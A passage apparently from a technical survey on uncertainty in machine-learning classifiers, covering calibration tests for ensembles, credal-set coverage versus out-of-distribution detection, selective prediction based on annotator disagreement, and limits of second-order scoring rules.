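Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, introduced the first such test for ensembles. Its null hypothesis is that at least one weighting of the members, the same for every item, gives a calibrated mixture. At a significance level of 5 percent, the steps are:

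1. Choose random weights, draw a random sample of the test items, and draw an artificial label for each item from the mixture's prediction. The mixture is calibrated for these labels by construction, so any calibration error is due to chance.
2. Repeat this 100 times and find the error that only 5 percent of the repetitions exceed.
3. Return to the real labels and search for the weights with the lowest calibration error.
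4. Reject the null hypothesis if even this lowest error is above the limit from step 2.

Mortier and colleagues measured the test's error rates on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 items, ten ensemble members and ten labels. The results depended on the measure of calibration error. With ECE, the test rarely rejected ensembles that had a calibrated mixture and was reasonably good at rejecting those that had none. With a kernel-based measure, it rejected too many ensembles that had a calibrated mixture. With a measure based on the chi-squared statistic, it failed to reject many ensembles that had none when the true distribution lay between the set and the nearest corner of the simplex.

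They then tested ten deep ensembles on six real datasets. Nine passed when the test checked only the top label, but four passed when it checked each label separately. Passing did not make the mixture a good classifier. The plain average of one CIFAR-10 ensemble was 83 percent accurate, with an ECE of 0.168. The weights from the test reduced the ECE to 0.015, but accuracy fell to 76 percent, below the 78 percent of a single network.

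Fixed weights are a strong restriction, because one member may be better on animals and another on vehicles. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, let the weights depend on the item. Their null hypothesis is that some function w(x) makes the mixture

Σ wₘ(x) pₘ(x)

calibrated, where pₘ(x) is member m's prediction for item x. A small network learns the weights on separate data, using a proper score plus a penalty for calibration error. The test then draws artificial labels from this one mixture and compares their calibration errors with the real one. The older test draws its weights at random, and with more than a few members such mixtures mostly lie near the centre of the set.

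In simulations with 400 test items, the new test's rate of false rejections was close to the chosen significance level, while the older test usually rejected too rarely. With two labels, the new test's rate sometimes exceeded that level, because weights learned on other items may not be the best for the test items. Both tests had high power with two labels, even when the true distribution was only just outside the set. With ten labels, the new test missed fewer bad ensembles than the older test, except, again, with the kernel measure.

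The results on real images are harder to interpret. Both deep ensembles passed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks passed with a p-value of 1.00 when the error was based on KL divergence, but failed with a p-value of 0.00 when it was based on squared distance. Even the pass is suspicious, because p-values for a calibrated mixture should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In all 24 comparisons, the plain average of the members had the same pass or fail result as the mixture with learned weights.

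### Why passing the test is not enough

If the convex hull of the members' predictions contains the true distribution for every item, weights that vary by item can reproduce it exactly, and the resulting mixture is calibrated. Failing the 2025 test is therefore evidence that the hull does not contain the true distribution for some items. Failing the older test is weaker evidence, because the right weights may differ between items. Neither test estimates coverage, and sets with 95 percent coverage could fail given enough test items.

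The reasoning also requires each label to be a randomly chosen annotator's vote. With majority labels, a set that contains only the exact annotator distribution can fail, for the same reason that a perfect description of the annotators had an ECE of 0.25 on ChaosNLI.

Passing proves less, because many wrong predictions are calibrated. For example, the earlier classifier is calibrated even though it predicts (0.6, 0.4) for every item and no item has that distribution. An ensemble of identical copies of this classifier passes both tests, but its credal sets are single points with zero coverage.

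Very large sets also pass the test. Suppose each member predicts the same label with certainty for every input, as most members of the relative-likelihood ensemble do at α = 0, and the members together cover all three labels. The set is then the whole triangle, and weighting the members so that each label's total weight equals its overall frequency gives a calibrated mixture. Mortier and colleagues say that a set should be as small as possible as well as valid, but their test measures only calibration.

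### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model should be more uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. To test this, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar items and check whether the unfamiliar ones get higher epistemic uncertainty. For a credal set Q, Löhr and colleagues use the entropy difference introduced earlier, which is the upper entropy minus the lower entropy:

EU(Q) = max H(p) − min H(p), over all p in Q

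The upper entropy is easy to compute because entropy has a single peak. The lower entropy is always at a corner of the set, and a numerical search can stop at the wrong corner. In the earlier three-member example, the search could stop at (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which has an entropy of 1.36 bits, although the lower entropy is 1.30 bits.

The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

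Löhr and colleagues compared 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 images from each of five other datasets. The table gives results for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (objects and animals from other classes). Coverage is measured on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-10H votes.

| Method | Coverage | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.948 | 0.916 |
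| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 0.634 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.4 | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.582 | 0.700 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.450 | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.331 | 0.907 | 0.880 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.094 | 0.943 | 0.912 |

For the relative-likelihood ensemble, the two tests rank the five settings in exactly opposite order. Coverage is highest at α = 0.2, but at that setting the ensemble distinguishes house numbers from familiar images barely better than chance.

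Coverage and AUROC conflict because coverage depends on how wide the sets are for familiar images, while AUROC depends on whether the sets for unfamiliar images are wider. Lowering α admits weaker members, which disagree even about ordinary photographs of cats and trucks, so the sets for familiar images widen and contain more annotator distributions. The sets for unfamiliar images were already wide, and with ten labels the entropy difference cannot exceed 3.32 bits, so the gap between the two groups narrows. At α = 0, every set would be the whole simplex, so coverage would be 1 and AUROC would be 0.5.

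Sets that are too small can also give an AUROC of 0.5. When Löhr and colleagues dropped 95 percent of the 20 members in credal ensembling, only one remained. Every set was then a single point with an uncertainty of zero, so the AUROC was 0.500 on all five datasets.

Between these extremes, tiny differences in width are enough for good detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Dividing every uncertainty by 100 would not change the AUROC. For example, the credal deep ensembles' sets on CIFAR-10 were almost single points, yet their AUROC on SVHN was 0.943.

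Detection results alone therefore don't show that a paper's credal sets contain the annotators' distributions. Tuning α for detection would select 1.0, the setting at which the sets miss those distributions for half the images. Löhr and colleagues take the high AUROC at α = 1.0 as a sign that their method represents epistemic uncertainty well, but it only shows that the method ranks the images in the detection test well. Papers should report coverage, efficiency and AUROC for the same setting.

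Users who need both good detection and high coverage could rank items by the uncertainty of the ensemble at α = 1.0, then widen its intervals by a margin chosen on items with many votes. The widening would raise coverage without affecting the ranking, which is computed beforehand.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a weak test of how well a model estimates uncertainty on items that annotators disagree about. Nobody has asked annotators to label house numbers with classes such as frog or ship, so there is no annotator distribution for the set to contain. A model can recognise that house numbers are unfamiliar and still be wrong about which cats people mistake for dogs.

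### Withholding an answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the item to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain when the probability of the top label is below a threshold. This rule works poorly if a model trained on majority labels is confident about items that annotators disagree on.

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, base the decision to abstain on an estimate of the annotators' votes. They train a language model, RoBERTa-large, on majority labels. They then train a much smaller network on ChaosNLI votes to predict the annotator distribution from the language model's internal representation of an item. The system abstains if the language model's prediction is too far from the predicted annotator distribution.

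When both networks predict an even split, the distance between their predictions is zero even though there is no clear answer to give. Some versions therefore add the entropy of the language model's prediction to the distance. The table shows results on 312 test items from ChaosNLI, averaged over five random starts. AUROC here measures how well a rule separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Rule for abstaining | Items answered at 80% accuracy | Items answered at 90% accuracy | AUROC |
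|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 62% | 8% | 0.672 |
| KL divergence | 62% | 25% | 0.677 |
| KL divergence plus entropy | 73% | 36% | 0.740 |
| Total variation distance | 71% | 35% | 0.733 |
| Total variation distance plus entropy | 76% | 36% | 0.756 |

With the best rules, the system could answer about four times as many items at 90 percent accuracy as with the top-probability rule. But the comparison favours the best rules, because the second network was trained on items with 100 votes each and the top-probability rule used none of those votes. A fairer baseline would abstain whenever the second network alone predicted strong disagreement. Comparing the best rules with that baseline would show whether using the distance between the two predictions improves the results.

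The gains were smaller on other NLI data. On ANLI, a dataset of items written to fool models, AUROC rose from 0.45 to at most 0.53, which is hardly better than guessing. On WANLI, it rose only from 0.629 to 0.635. Both networks depend on the same internal representation, so if it lacks important information about an unusual item, both predictions can be wrong in the same way.

Khurana and colleagues found no hate speech dataset with more than five labels per post, so they trained a small network for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts, and combined the networks' predictions to estimate a crowd's judgement. On the main test set, this was no better than the top-probability rule (AUROC 0.779 against 0.781). On HateCheck, a set of test cases the models had not seen, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.83. However, they reported whichever group of annotators worked best on each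 unseen dataset, so the gains on those datasets are probably overstated.

Later results suggest that abstention is a weak way to compare measures of epistemic uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues compared credal sets with weighted predictions, the entropy difference had the lowest average score in all four main abstention tests, but the gaps were small. They explain that every measure ranks the predictions of the same networks, which are already accurate, so rejecting different items still gives similar accuracy.

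Abstention also rewards a model for recognising disagreement among annotators rather than its own ignorance. If a model correctly predicts that annotators split evenly between two labels, any single label will disagree with half of them. Abstaining therefore raises accuracy, even though the predicted distribution is exactly right. A user who wants that distribution would be better served if the model reported it.

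### What a loss on single labels cannot reward

Single labels limit training as well as testing. Some networks, such as the Dirichlet networks described earlier, represent uncertainty due to lack of knowledge by how widely they spread probability over the possible label distributions. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any loss gives such a network an incentive to report this uncertainty accurately. A loss is strictly proper in this setting if a learner minimises its expected loss only by reporting its actual belief.

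The central difficulty takes a few lines to show. Suppose a learner believes Q but reports R, and the loss for label k is L(R, k). The expected loss is

Σ mₖ L(R, k)

where mₖ is the average probability of label k under Q. The learner's belief affects the result only through this average. Now compare a learner that is certain of an even split between two labels with one that is certain of a unanimous vote but has no idea for which label. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so every possible report has the same expected loss for both learners. No report can be the only best one for the first learner and a different report the only best one for the second. A strictly proper loss therefore cannot exist.

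Bengs and colleagues prove their theorem for two kinds of loss. The first is almost continuous and falls exactly when the average probability of the observed label rises. The second is sometimes lower for a prediction that gives the observed label a lower average probability, as can happen when a penalty pushes predictions towards being flat, and it must also meet a condition on the losses for the other labels. They acknowledge that some losses fit neither kind.

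As worded in the January 2023 preprint, the theorem is that such losses cannot even be proper, where a proper loss is one that never scores an honest report worse than another. This is too strong, because with two labels the Brier score of the average prediction is a loss of the first kind and is proper, although it gives the same score to all beliefs with the same average. The paper's conclusion is only that no strictly proper loss seems to exist, and the argument above supports this.

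A common type of loss has this problem. It averages the cross-entropy over the reported distribution and adds a penalty for being far from uniform. The average alone is lowest when the distribution is concentrated on a single point, however little the network has learned, so the width of the distribution that minimizes the full loss depends on the size of the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

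The same argument applies if R is a credal set, since the expected loss still depends only on the average. Relative-likelihood ensembles and conformal methods avoid the problem because they don't rely on a loss to make the width accurate. Relative-likelihood ensembles get the width from the plausibility threshold, and conformal methods get it from the calibration items.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning to report epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the answer. They assume that the loss is computed from one label at a time, but two later papers drop this assumption.

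Suppose half the items have the distribution (0.9, 0.1), the other half have (0.3, 0.7), and a network cannot distinguish the two groups. With one vote per item, 60 percent of the votes are for the first label, the same as if every item had the distribution (0.6, 0.4). With two independent votes per item, we can detect that the items differ, because both votes are for the first label on 45 percent of the items, rather than the 36 percent expected if every item had the distribution (0.6, 0.4).

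*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs for training. The model predicts one response to an item, then predicts a second after seeing the first. If the model has already learned the annotator distribution for that item, the first response adds no information about the second. In the example, a vote for the first label should raise the predicted probability of another such vote from 0.60 to 0.75, and the size of this change measures the model's uncertainty about the distribution. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated if it uses the first response whenever that helps predict the second. Its estimates of its own error are then right on average and can be turned into confidence intervals for the true probabilities. The method did better than existing techniques on ambiguous images, synthetic language and navigation tasks.

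*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to k independent labels per item. It guarantees that the predicted aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over all items that receive the same prediction, but the estimate for any one item can still be wrong. The amount of data needed grows with the number of possible combinations of k labels. Three possible labels give 9 pairs and 27 triples, while ten give 100 pairs and 1,000 triples. Small values of k already give useful estimates, but the best balance between more labels per item and more items is an open question.
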